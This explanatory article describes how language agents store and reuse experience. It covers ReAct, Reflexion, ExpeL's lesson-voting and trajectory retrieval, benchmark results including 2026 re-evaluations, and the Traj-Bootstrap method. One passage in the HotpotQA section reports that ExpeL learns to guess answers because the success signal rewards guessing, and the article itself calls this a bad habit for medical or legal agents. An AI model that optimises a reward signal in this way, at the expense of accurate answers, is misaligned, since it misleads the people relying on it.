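# How language agents store and reuse experience: ExpeL, hand-picked examples and learned memory

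## What is an agent's memory, and what does it mean for it to be learned?

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a web shop, a database, a code interpreter or a simulated kitchen. At each step, it reads an observation and chooses an action. The agent's memory is whatever carries information from earlier steps or tasks into the present choice. Training sets the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) before the agent starts work, and after that the model responds only to the input it receives. The agent can therefore use what it found out earlier only if that information comes back as input, usually text, or someone trains it into the weights.

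Research on agent memory grew rapidly from around 2023 and has become hard to navigate. Hu, Liu and colleagues surveyed the field in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) and found that papers on "agent memory" often differ in both their methods and their assumptions. They sort memory by purpose. Factual memory records information about users and the world, working memory keeps track of the current task, and experiential memory helps the agent get better at solving tasks. A well-known example of experiential memory is *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent collects its own attempts at practice tasks and reuses them on new ones.

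### One household task

Suppose an agent has to heat a pan and put it on the countertop. The task follows a template from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). The simulator first lists the furniture (cabinets, countertops, drawers, stoveburners, a fridge, a microwave) but not where the pan is. The rule-based expert that Shridhar and colleagues wrote for such tasks has six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object in it, find the destination, and put the object down. Agents in this simulator heat objects in the microwave, even pans.

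Language models commonly tackle this with ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a loop of reasoning and acting. The model first writes a thought in plain language, for example that pans tend to be on stoveburners, so it should check stoveburner 1. The thought changes nothing in the kitchen. The model then writes an action, "go to stoveburner 1", and the simulator returns an observation that there is a pot there but no pan. The agent finds the pan on stoveburner 2, heats it in the microwave and puts it on the countertop. If it had tried to take a pan that wasn't there, the simulator would have returned "Nothing happens" without explaining why. The full record of observations, thoughts, actions and outcome is called a trajectory.

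Formally, at step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of past observations and actions, and its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ picks the next action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is everything one can write in language. A thought is an action from $L$. It returns no observation, but it stays in the context, where later steps can use it. In 2022, thoughts substantially improved results with Google's PaLM-540B model. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of ALFWorld's 134 test games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. An agent trained by imitation on 100,000 expert trajectories per task type solved 37%.

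Yao and colleagues had PaLM play ALFWorld without training it for the task. For each task type, they wrote three trajectories by hand and put two of them in the prompt as demonstrations, which are worked examples for the model to follow. Learning a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Scores varied with the choice and order of examples, from 48% to 71% across six prompts that each used an ordered pair from the same three trajectories. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced success in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between demonstrations and test tasks, not to the reasoning interleaved with the actions.

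### What disappears with the context

Everything in this loop sits in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) equates the context window with working memory. While the task runs, the agent can look back and see that stoveburner 1 held only a pot. When the task ends, the program empties the window and starts the next task with a new instruction and the same two demonstrations. The agent loses the pan's location, which would be of little use in a different kitchen, but it also loses the sequence of commands that worked and the hunch that pans are kept near the stove.

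Zhao and colleagues show the problem in a ReAct run on a nearly identical task, where the agent had to cool a pan. The agent planned to search countertops, cabinets and drawers, but the pan was on a stoveburner. The run ended with the agent trying to take a pan from a countertop that held only a mug. If the same model starts again in the same kitchen the next day with an empty context, there is little reason to expect a different result.

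Even with larger context windows, an agent needs a way to choose what goes in. Du gives two reasons for not simply keeping everything. The computation needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to every other, rises with the square of the length. Models also recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

### Reflexion: memory for one task

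*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent carry lessons from one attempt at a task to the next. In ALFWorld, the agent attempts the task using ReAct, and an evaluator scores the trajectory. Because ALFWorld signals only completion, one version of the evaluator used a hand-written rule that stopped the attempt and triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. A language model then reads the failed trajectory and writes a reflection, which is a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The program resets the environment and adds the reflection to the context, and the agent retries the same task. To save space, the memory holds only the last one to three reflections.

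Their printed example asks the agent to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first try, the agent took the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2, and twice tried to use a lamp that was not there. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. It still took the mug first, so the advice about order did not help. The lamp's location did help, but that information is useless in any other room.

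After 12 rounds, ReAct with Reflexion had solved 130 of the 134 games, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting. On questions from HotpotQA, a test of reasoning over Wikipedia, agents that wrote reflections scored 8 points higher than agents that only saw their most recent trajectory, so the written diagnosis helped beyond the record of the failure itself.

The method depends heavily on its feedback, though. On 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and adding reflection and self-written tests raised that to 68%. Reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent could not tell when a program was already right and went on to break it. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and wrote no useful reflections.

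Reflexion's memory also ends with the task, so a reflection about a pan in one kitchen isn't available in the next. The method also needs a second attempt, which a customer or a live website may not allow. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) likewise describes Reflexion as improving an agent within a task and ExpeL as carrying what the agent learned from one task to another.

### Where to keep experience from other tasks

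There are several places to put cross-task experience, and the pan looks different in each.

The simplest form of memory is a **hand-picked demonstration**. Before the agent starts, a person writes or selects a trajectory, perhaps of an agent heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The agent then sees that same example in every heating task. The example shows the command format and the order of the subgoals, but includes nothing the agent has discovered since it started.

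With **retrieved trajectories**, the program saves the agent's own runs in an experience pool and looks up the ones most like the present task. The lookup usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Nearest-neighbor retrieval returns the $k$ stored items whose embeddings lie closest to that of the new task. ExpeL measures closeness by the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) and retrieves only successful runs. Suppose the pool holds one run that cooled a pan and another that heated a potato, both of which appear among the trajectories in *ExpeL*. An agent asked to heat a pan could learn where to look for the pan from the first run and how to heat it from the second. Similarity of wording doesn't determine which run is more useful, and Du identifies this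 gap between similarity and usefulness as the main bottleneck in retrieval.

**Written lessons** are rules stored in place of the trajectory. ExpeL's list includes looking for a pan on a stoveburner or countertop before a cabinet or drawer, and using a microwave for heating. These rules take up far less space than a trajectory, and the second also applies to potatoes, but neither gives the exact commands.

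**Parametric memory** is stored in the model's weights rather than as text the agent can look up. Fine-tuning creates it by continuing the model's training on saved trajectories until the model goes to the stoveburner unprompted. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is more common and needs fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction to it, $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the thin dimension) of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers can keep the correction, called an adapter, in a separate file and load or remove it. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) uses "parametric memory" more narrowly, for information in the parameters of a dedicated memory module.

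*ReAct* contains an early example of this. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful HotpotQA trajectories, and the 62-billion-parameter model then beat every prompting method they had tried on the 540-billion-parameter one. A drawback is that nobody can delete a bad memory from the weights the way a user of ExpeL can delete a bad lesson. Frequent updates also tend to overwrite older abilities. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) treat this "catastrophic forgetting" as the persistent weakness of learning in weights, and they propose combining quick learning through the context with occasional, careful updates to the model.

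None of these stores is sure to help. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared several on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On web tasks, distilled workflows and strategies could beat plain retrieval of past trajectories, but on tool-use tasks several of the more elaborate methods did worse than plain retrieval. *REM* (2026) found that stored experience which helped coding agents of middling ability lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points. That result rests on five models with one run per condition, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable, but their direction is a reason not to assume that more memory makes an agent better.

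### Three senses of "learned"

Papers describe nearly all of these systems as learning, and they do not mean the same thing by it. Du's notation helps to pull the meanings apart:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t),\, g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

The agent chooses action $a_t$ based on its input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$ and what the reading rule $R$ retrieves from the store $M_t$. The updating rule $U$ then revises the store using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. "Learned" can describe the store, the rules or the model's weights $\theta$.

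If "learned" describes the store $M$, it means that the contents come from the agent's own experience rather than from a person, and nothing needs to be trained. Zhao and colleagues open *ExpeL* with Tom Mitchell's definition, which says that a program learns if its performance improves with experience. An agent whose only change is a growing text file can meet that definition.

If "learned" describes $R$ and $U$, training has shaped the memory policy, the procedure that decides what to store, change, delete and retrieve. Most systems have an untrained policy. Either a programmer hard-codes it ("fetch the two nearest trajectories"), or the language model decides case by case from instructions in its prompt. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls these prescribed and deliberative policies. It argues that an agent that rewrites its strategies in language still has an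 untrained policy, because most such systems don't use later success or failure to train the decisions about what to store. Many systems with a trained policy optimize it in advance and then freeze it, while the contents of the store keep changing.

If it describes $\theta$, the experience itself has gone into the weights. That is parametric memory.

Only the contents of ExpeL's memory store are learned. Its lessons and trajectories come from its own practice, but its designers fixed the retrieval rule and the scheme for keeping or dropping lessons, and the model's weights don't change. GPT-4 chooses which lessons to add, edit or vote down, so the updating rule is partly deliberative, but no training improves those choices. The term "learned memory" is best kept for systems in which the policy or the weights are trained, which excludes ExpeL.

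### The benchmarks and their scores

The table lists eight tests that recur across this literature. In the first five, the agent acts over several steps. In the other three, it submits a program or an answer, which it may draft and revise first.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What counts as solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Carries out household tasks of six types through text commands | The task is complete within the step limit |
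| WebShop | Searches a simulated store of 1.18 million products for an item a customer describes | The purchase meets every requirement |
| HotpotQA | Answers questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages | The answer matches the reference exactly |
| InterCode-SQL | Queries a live database, reads the results and tries again | The final query returns the right data |
| Wordcraft | Combines elements in a crafting game to make a target item | The target appears within the step limit |
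| HumanEval | Writes short Python functions from descriptions | The code passes the hidden tests |
| MATH | Solves competition mathematics problems | The final answer is correct |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves recent programming-contest problems, dated so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data | The code passes the hidden tests |

Success rate, the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted, depends on the model, the step limit and the number of tries. ReAct scored 71% on ALFWorld in the best run by Yao and colleagues, but 40% when Zhao and colleagues ran it on the same 134 games with a different model, GPT-3.5, and a limit of 20 steps. Reflexion solved 130 out of 134 games, counting a game as solved if any of its trials succeeded. Comparisons between memory methods are most reliable within a single paper, but even there, a score near 50% on 134 games has a standard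 error of about four points, so small differences can be due to chance.

Pass@1, the usual measure for code, is the share of problems for which a single submitted program passes all the hidden tests. If a model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them pass, the estimated pass@1 for that problem is $c/n$. Reflexion's score counts as pass@1 even though it revises its drafts, because it checks them only against tests it wrote itself and then submits one program. In 2023 it scored 91% on HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it scored 77%, below the 80% for GPT-4 alone. There, 16% of the programs that passed Reflexion's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

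Scores that high leave little room for memory to improve them. The same is true of MATH, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the benchmarks on which models and agents can now exceed 90%.

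## How does ExpeL turn trial and error into examples and lessons?

ExpeL, an agent by Zhao and colleagues, stores experience both as trajectories to retrieve and as written lessons. The agent first attempts a set of practice tasks, with retries. A language model then reads those attempts and writes lessons from them. At test time, the agent gets one attempt at each new task, with the lessons and its most relevant past successes in its context. The memory stays fixed during testing, so the agent can't use what it learns on one test task in the next.

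### Collecting attempts

On each practice task, GPT-3.5 runs the ReAct loop with hand-picked demonstrations in its context. It has at most 7 steps for a HotpotQA question, 15 for a WebShop purchase and 20 for an ALFWorld game. If it fails, it writes a reflection, as in Reflexion, and starts the task again with all its reflections so far in view. Let $\tau_{n,z}$ be the trajectory of trial $z$ on task $n$, and let $\nu_{n,z}$ be the reflections available on that trial. Then

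$$\nu_{n,z+1} = \mathrm{concat}\big(\nu_{n,z},\ \mathrm{LLM}_{\text{reflect}}(\tau_{n,z})\big),$$

where $\nu_{n,0}$ is empty. The agent moves on when it succeeds or has used up three retries. Every trajectory goes into the experience pool, including the failures.

Unlike Reflexion, ExpeL retries tasks mainly to collect material for examples and lessons. Suppose the agent fails twice to cool a pan and succeeds on the third attempt. ExpeL adds the success to the pool, where the agent can retrieve it later, and pairs it with each of the two failures for comparison. If the agent solves a task on the first attempt, the pool gains a success but no pair. If the agent never solves a task, the published pseudocode makes no use of its failures, so the hardest practice tasks contribute nothing to the lessons.

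All of this needs a reliable signal of success. The benchmarks supply one, for example by marking a HotpotQA answer correct or incorrect.

### Writing lessons and voting on them

GPT-4 writes the lessons. It starts with an empty list and reads the pairs one at a time, looking for what the agent did wrong in the failed attempt and right in the successful one. It then reads groups of successes from different tasks, up to eight at a time (four for WebShop), and looks for habits they share. The current list $\hat\iota$ is part of the prompt each time, and GPT-4 revises it in light of the new evidence $c$:

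$$\hat\iota \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}_{\text{insights}}(c,\ \hat\iota).$$

ExpeL prompts GPT-4 to write lessons as general, high-level rules that do not mention particular trials. GPT-4 can change the list only through operations, using at most four per reading and at most one on any existing lesson. Each lesson has an importance count, which the operations change.

| Operation | When GPT-4 should use it | Effect on the count |
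|---|---|---|
| ADD | A new lesson differs from the existing ones and would help on other tasks | Starts at 2 |
| UPVOTE | An existing lesson is strongly relevant | Rises by 1 |
| EDIT | An existing lesson is too narrow or could be better | Rises by 1, with new wording |
| DOWNVOTE | A lesson contradicts or duplicates another | Falls by 1; ExpeL deletes the lesson at 0 |

Two made-up lessons illustrate how the count changes. GPT-4 compares a failed search for a pan with a successful one and adds the lesson "look for pans on stoveburners", which starts at 2. After comparing another failure and success involving a pan, it upvotes the lesson, raising the count to 3. GPT-4 then reads eight successes in which the agent found various objects near where people use them, and edits the lesson to cover any object and its typical use. The edit raises the count to 4. A later downvote for overlap with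 another lesson lowers it to 3. GPT-4 also adds "search every cabinet first", again at 2. It downvotes this lesson after reading a success in which the agent skipped the cabinets, lowering the count to 1. A second downvote for the same reason lowers it to 0, and ExpeL deletes the lesson.

Because each lesson starts at 2 points, a single vote against it cannot remove it. Zhao and colleagues wanted this tolerance because even a successful trajectory can contain poor choices that lead GPT-4 to a bad lesson. Their released code is stricter when the list is over-full. A vote against a lesson then subtracts 3 points, enough to delete a new one immediately. The code also discards a proposed lesson if its text matches an existing one.

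The count's weakness is that it records only GPT-4's opinion of a lesson. ExpeL never runs the agent with and without the lesson to see whether it helps. A useless lesson that GPT-4 never votes on stays on the list indefinitely with a count of 2.

The lists that Zhao and colleagues print suggest that the voting doesn't remove all repeated or conflicting lessons. Two of the 13 lessons for HotpotQA give nearly the same advice about keeping track of each entity's attributes in a comparison. Among the 15 for WebShop, one warns against overly specific search terms and another recommends putting every requirement into the search query, so an agent would have trouble following both.

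### One attempt at a new task

At test time, ExpeL puts the whole list of lessons into the prompt. It then compares the new task's description with those in the pool and retrieves successful attempts at the most similar tasks, two for ALFWorld and WebShop and up to six for HotpotQA. These replace the fixed demonstrations in the ReAct prompt.

ExpeL retrieves trajectories to suit the task at hand, but it gives the agent the same lessons for every task in a benchmark, so an agent looking for soap also reads lessons about pans. The extra text increases the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The average HotpotQA trajectory used about 4,310 tokens with ExpeL and 1,320 with ReAct. The increase was smaller on ALFWorld, from 2,051 to 2,857.

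In the cool-a-pan game where ReAct failed, the ExpeL agent put stoveburners first in its search plan and found the pan at the second one it checked. In another game, it picked up a vase while looking for a potato, noticed the mistake, put the vase back and finished the task. Zhao and colleagues saw ReAct agents occasionally notice such mistakes but never put the wrong object back. They print a lesson beside each of these ExpeL runs as a "possible" influence. The label is fair because they matched lessons to behavior by reading the runs and did not test whether the behavior disappeared when the lesson was removed.

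### Results in 2023

Zhao and colleagues used 100 HotpotQA questions, 134 ALFWorld games and 100 WebShop tasks. They describe their "four-fold validation" as training on half of the tasks, testing on the other half, and then swapping the halves. The agent therefore practiced on only about 50 tasks for HotpotQA or WebShop, and 67 for ALFWorld. GPT-3.5 chose every agent's actions at test time.

| Agent | HotpotQA, solved | ALFWorld, solved | WebShop, mean reward |
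|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28% | 40% | 0.665 |
| ExpeL, lessons only | 36% | 50% | 0.675 |
| ExpeL, retrieval only | 31% | 55% | 0.670 |
| ExpeL, both | 39% | 59% | 0.701 |

The WebShop reward gives partial credit for buying an item that meets some of the customer's requirements. When only fully correct purchases count, the lessons-only agent solved 37% of WebShop tasks and the retrieval-only agent solved 38%.

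The standard errors for ExpeL's own scores, 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 0.3 on ALFWorld, measure the spread between folds, not how much the scores would vary on a fresh set of tasks. That variation matters more with samples this small. If each task is treated as an independent draw, the 19-point gain on ALFWorld is roughly three standard errors and the 11-point gain on HotpotQA is under two. This is probably too pessimistic, because all the agents faced the same tasks. The ALFWorld result is solid. The HotpotQA gain is likely real, but its size is uncertain, and gaps of one to five points between versions of ExpeL could easily be noise.

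Reflexion had an advantage in this comparison because it could retry the test tasks. After three retries it reached 40% on HotpotQA and 54% on ALFWorld, while ExpeL reached 39% and 59% in a single attempt. Zhao and colleagues report that Reflexion had a higher success rate on WebShop. ExpeL's single-attempt score is the relevant one when retries are impossible.

Zhao and colleagues also let ExpeL retry failed ALFWorld games using Reflexion. Three retries raised ExpeL's score from 59% to 64% and ReAct's from 40% to 54%. The researchers call ExpeL and Reflexion synergistic, and the combination did score best. But retries added less to ExpeL's score than to ReAct's, so practice seems to have already taught ExpeL some of what it would otherwise have learned by retrying.

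### Why lessons suited one benchmark and examples another

Lessons helped more than retrieved examples on HotpotQA but less on ALFWorld. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences between the tasks. A HotpotQA agent has only three commands (search Wikipedia, look up a keyword on the page, submit an answer), and the hard part is deciding what to search for and how to interpret the results. General advice can help with that across many questions. ALFWorld requires particular commands in a particular order, which a trajectory shows exactly. WebShop requires some of both, and the agent with only lessons and the agent with only examples performed almost equally well there.

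The scores by type of household task support this account, with some surprises.

| ALFWorld task | ReAct | Lessons only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 50% | 61% | 73% | 83% |
| Clean it first | 61% | 87% | 74% | 74% |
| Heat it first | 13% | 12% | 43% | 43% |
| Cool it first | 71% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| Examine it under a lamp | 0% | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 0% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

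The printed list of lessons for ALFWorld includes the advice to use a microwave for heating. The lessons-only agent still solved no more of the heating games than ReAct did, so the difficulty was evidently not in knowing which appliance to use. Retrieved trajectories more than tripled the score.

The lamp games are even harder to explain with a general rule. The agent has to pick up the object, find a lamp and switch it on, and the command "examine mug" does nothing useful. In one printed run, ReAct tried to examine the mug, open it, look inside it, lift it and move it, until it ran out of steps. The ExpeL agent picked up the mug, found a lamp and turned it on. One of the printed lessons is to physically interact with an object that needs examining, which is correct but doesn't mention the lamp.

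In cleaning games, by contrast, adding retrieved trajectories to the lessons lowered the score from 87% to 74%. The six task types share 134 games, or about 22 each on average, so the gap is roughly three games and may be due to chance. Still, the table offers little evidence that using both forms of memory is best for every kind of task.

On HotpotQA, one lesson recommends that an agent whose searches have failed go back over what it has already seen, in case the answer is there. This lesson seems to have changed how the agent finished a question about which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939. ReAct answered that no information was available. The ExpeL agent had found a player named James Carlos McNatt in its first search. On its last step, it went back to that result, reasoned that McNatt was the only player mentioned so far, and correctly guessed the Oklahoma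 Sooners.

ExpeL learns whatever the success signal rewards, which on HotpotQA includes guessing. Guessing is the better strategy there because a wrong answer scores no lower than "unknown", but it would be a bad habit in an agent that gives medical or legal information.

### What happened when parts were changed

Several further experiments tested where the gains came from. In one, Zhao and colleagues studied the agent's mistakes on HotpotQA and wrote ten lessons by hand, most of them about specific errors such as repeating a search or inventing commands. The agent scored 32% with these lessons and 39% with the ones GPT-4 wrote. The result favors automatic lesson-writing, but it compares GPT-4 with a single hand-written list, and another person might have written a better one.

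The score was also 32% when GPT-3.5 wrote the lessons. In the main result, GPT-4 wrote them for ExpeL, while ReAct had no such help. Zhao and colleagues describe the agents with GPT-3.5 lessons as variants of ExpeL, which suggests that they kept the retrieved examples. If so, their score should be compared with the 31% that retrieval achieved alone, and lessons from GPT-3.5 added almost nothing. Much of ExpeL's benefit on HotpotQA would then have come from using a stronger model to write lessons for a weaker one.

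To write useful lessons, a capable model like GPT-4 also needed records of the agent's own attempts. When the lessons came only from the initial hand-picked demonstrations, the agent did no better than ReAct. It improved when it could collect its own attempts without retries, and improved again with retries, which produce pairs of failures and successes.

Adding the agent's reflections, which are its written diagnoses of failure, to the material used to write lessons lowered the HotpotQA score to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that reflections sometimes contain invented explanations, which then mislead the model writing the lessons. A false diagnosis can do more harm in ExpeL than in Reflexion, where it is discarded when the task ends, because ExpeL can turn it into a rule that the agent reads before every task.

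ExpeL varied how the program chose examples for ALFWorld. Picking those with the most similar task descriptions gave a success rate of 59%, while picking successes at random from the pool gave 42.5%, barely above ReAct's 40%. Random picks also did worse than using lessons without retrieving any examples, which gave 50%. Coming from a successful attempt is therefore not enough to make an example useful, and a mismatched example may lower the success rate.

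Another version searched for new examples during the task, using the agent's latest thought as the query because it describes what the agent needs at that moment. This version scored 48.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it did worse because the examples kept changing in the middle of an attempt, which made the agent's behavior less stable.

### Moving lessons to another task

Lessons might also help on tasks the agent has never practiced. Zhao and colleagues tested this with FEVER, a benchmark in which the agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to do either. The agent uses the same Wikipedia tool as on HotpotQA, but answers with a verdict instead of a name or a fact.

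To apply the HotpotQA lessons to FEVER, ExpeL gives them to GPT-4 with a few worked FEVER examples and has it write a short paragraph of instructions. These recommend precise searches, synonyms when a search fails, and checking the evidence against the claim before deciding. There were no past FEVER runs to retrieve, so the agent used fixed demonstrations along with the instructions. It scored 70%, compared with 63% for ReAct. When GPT-4 adapted the lessons without seeing any FEVER examples, the agent scored 65%.

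The 7-point gain shows that the instructions helped, but it is less clear how much of it came from HotpotQA, because the experiment had no version in which GPT-4 wrote instructions from the FEVER examples alone. The best available evidence for the HotpotQA lessons is the 65% score, which is only 2 points above ReAct, with a standard error of 1.7. FEVER is also very similar to HotpotQA, so this test gives no evidence that lessons about Wikipedia would help with very different tasks, such as those in a kitchen.

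### The limits of the original tests

All the environments were text-only and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always had the same result. WebShop normally draws some prices at random, but Zhao and colleagues replaced these with averages to make every run identical. Real websites change between visits, so a memorized sequence of clicks may stop working.

The full list of lessons also has to fit in the context window, which was easy with the 13 to 20 lessons in the printed lists. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent that kept learning for a long time would probably have to retrieve lessons as well as trajectories. They ran all their experiments in July and August 2023 with OpenAI models available only through the company's paid interface, so the results don't show how well ExpeL would work with other models.

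### ExpeL as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still compare new memory methods with ExpeL, but the name doesn't always refer to the same system. In *From Player to Master* (2026), which tests agents over a series of games against one opponent, the "ExpeL" baseline adds one short lesson to memory after each game. The paper's description of it doesn't mention voting or retrieval of past successes. The version in *ExpHarness* (2026) is closer to the original. It compares successes with failures, revises a shared list of rules and stores complete trajectories as examples. A low score for "ExpeL" may therefore be weak evidence about the original 2023 method.

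Two papers from 2026 give detailed results. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ExpeL with its own method, which trains a small model to write memories for the agent, on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents learn from ten environments in sequence, covering household tasks, tool use, web search, data analysis and web browsing, and tested them on nine. Its own method groups trajectories by the procedure they follow and writes lessons for each group.

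| Test | Model | ReAct | Retrieved trajectories | ExpeL | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms (Liang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 79.3 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 63.6 | 74.3 | 78.6 | 90.7 |
| ScienceWorld, test set (Liang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 18.4 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| Average over nine test sets (Qiu and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
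| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.1 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 48.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.5 |

ExpeL performs reasonably well for a method from 2023. It beats ReAct in six of the seven rows and trails the newest method by 2 to 12 points. The true gaps may be smaller, because each paper's own method comes first in every row and researchers usually tune their own system more carefully than a baseline. The models are also much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026, so these scores don't show whether ExpeL would help a leading model.

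ExpeL's lead over plain retrieval is smaller. It is ahead by 1 to 6 points in most rows, but behind with DeepSeek-V3.2. Liang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 72.4% in ALFWorld rooms it had not seen before, whether it used ExpeL or retrieved trajectories.

The averages from Qiu and colleagues also hide large differences between tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ExpeL raised the data-analysis score from 37.5 to 71.3 but lowered the web-browsing score from 48.1 to 32.8. The other memory methods in that comparison lowered the web-browsing score by about as much, so the drop was not specific to ExpeL.

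Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the lessons more directly in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (this is a different Zhao from ExpeL's). They altered one part of ExpeL's memory at a time and measured the effect on the agent's success. They blanked out the retrieved trajectories, shuffled their steps or swapped in trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also blanked out the lessons, damaged their wording, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols.

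With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, ALFWorld and WebShop, spoiling the trajectories generally hurt performance seriously, but spoiling the lessons usually made little difference. The pattern was similar with larger and newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53% of HotpotQA questions with ExpeL intact, and between 47% and 56% with the various kinds of spoiled lessons. Damaging the wording of the lessons is a fairly gentle test, since most of each sentence survives and a capable model could guess the rest. The small effect of replacing lessons with strings of symbols is much harder to explain this way, because the symbols contain no advice.

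This is in tension with the 2023 results, in which adding lessons to retrieval raised the HotpotQA score from 31% to 39%. One possible explanation is that Zhao, Wang and colleagues had each model write its own lessons, whereas the original GPT-3.5 agent used lessons written by GPT-4. Newer models may also already do much of what the lessons recommend, such as rephrasing a failed search.

For some questions, even the examples make little difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran ExpeL with Qwen3-32B on two other sets of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. With its memory intact, the agent answered 62% and 48% correctly. With spoiled trajectories or lessons, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second. They conclude that the model's existing knowledge was enough to answer most of the questions it got right.

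## How well can an agent learn by rereading its own successes?

When Zhao, Wang and colleagues damaged ExpeL's memory, losing the retrieved trajectories usually hurt the agent much more than losing the lessons. An agent might therefore get most of the benefit from trajectories alone. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tried this with a method called Traj-Bootstrap in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. The agent attempts a task, and the program saves the trajectory only if the attempt succeeds. The saved trajectories serve as demonstrations for later tasks. The agent writes no lessons or reflections, and the model's weights stay fixed.

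The experience pool starts with a few examples from people, and the agent adds its own successes. A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match for the next task, which should make success more likely. Each success then enlarges the pool. The prompt doesn't grow with the pool, because the program always retrieves the same number of examples, $k$.

Like ExpeL, the method needs a verifier to tell the program whether an attempt succeeded, and many everyday tasks don't have one. Sarukkai and Zhang, in *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe a similar agent that writes low-level machine-learning code, where the verifier compiles each program and runs tests on it.

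### Retrieval before every action

ExpeL chooses its examples once, at the start of a task, while Traj-Bootstrap chooses again before each action. The program first looks up trajectories with similar goals, and the model uses them to write a plan. At each step, the model writes down its reasoning about the latest observation. The program then searches the pool with three keys: the goal $g$, the plan $p$ and the current reasoning $r_t$. It compares each key with the corresponding part of a stored trajectory $j$ and averages the results:

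$$s_t(j) = \frac{\cos(g, g_j) + \cos(p, p_j) + \cos(r_t, r_j)}{3}.$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The agent chooses its action after reading the best-matching segments of past trajectories.

Some made-up similarities show how this could work when the agent has to heat a pan.

| Stored run | Goal | Plan | Reasoning, while looking for the pan | Average | Reasoning, with the pan in hand | Average |
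|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooled a pan | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Heated a potato | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The run that cooled a pan scores higher while the agent is searching for the pan, and the potato run scores higher once the agent has it. If the prompt had room for only one example and the program chose it at the start, the agent would have only one of these runs to follow.

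ExpeL did worse when it searched for new examples in the middle of a task, but it used only the agent's latest thought as the query. In Traj-Bootstrap, the goal and plan stay the same throughout the task, so the examples probably change less abruptly. That may be why switching examples did less harm in Traj-Bootstrap, but the two agents differ in other ways too.

### Choosing between pools and between trajectories

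Two agents that start with the same examples can end up with quite different pools. An early trajectory guides later attempts, and if these succeed, they enter the pool too, so one roundabout solution can influence many later ones. Sarukkai and colleagues developed two ways to improve the pool, which can be used separately or together.

One method selects whole pools of trajectories. Five copies of the agent work through the same training tasks, each with its own pool. Whenever the number of attempted tasks has doubled (at 20, 40, 80 and so on), the program ranks the pools by their agents' recent success rates and replaces the worst pool with a copy of the best. The idea comes from population-based training, in which developers train several models in parallel and replace weak ones with copies of strong ones. This preserves combinations of trajectories that work well together, for example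 because they cover different kinds of tasks, but it also discards any good trajectories in the losing pool.

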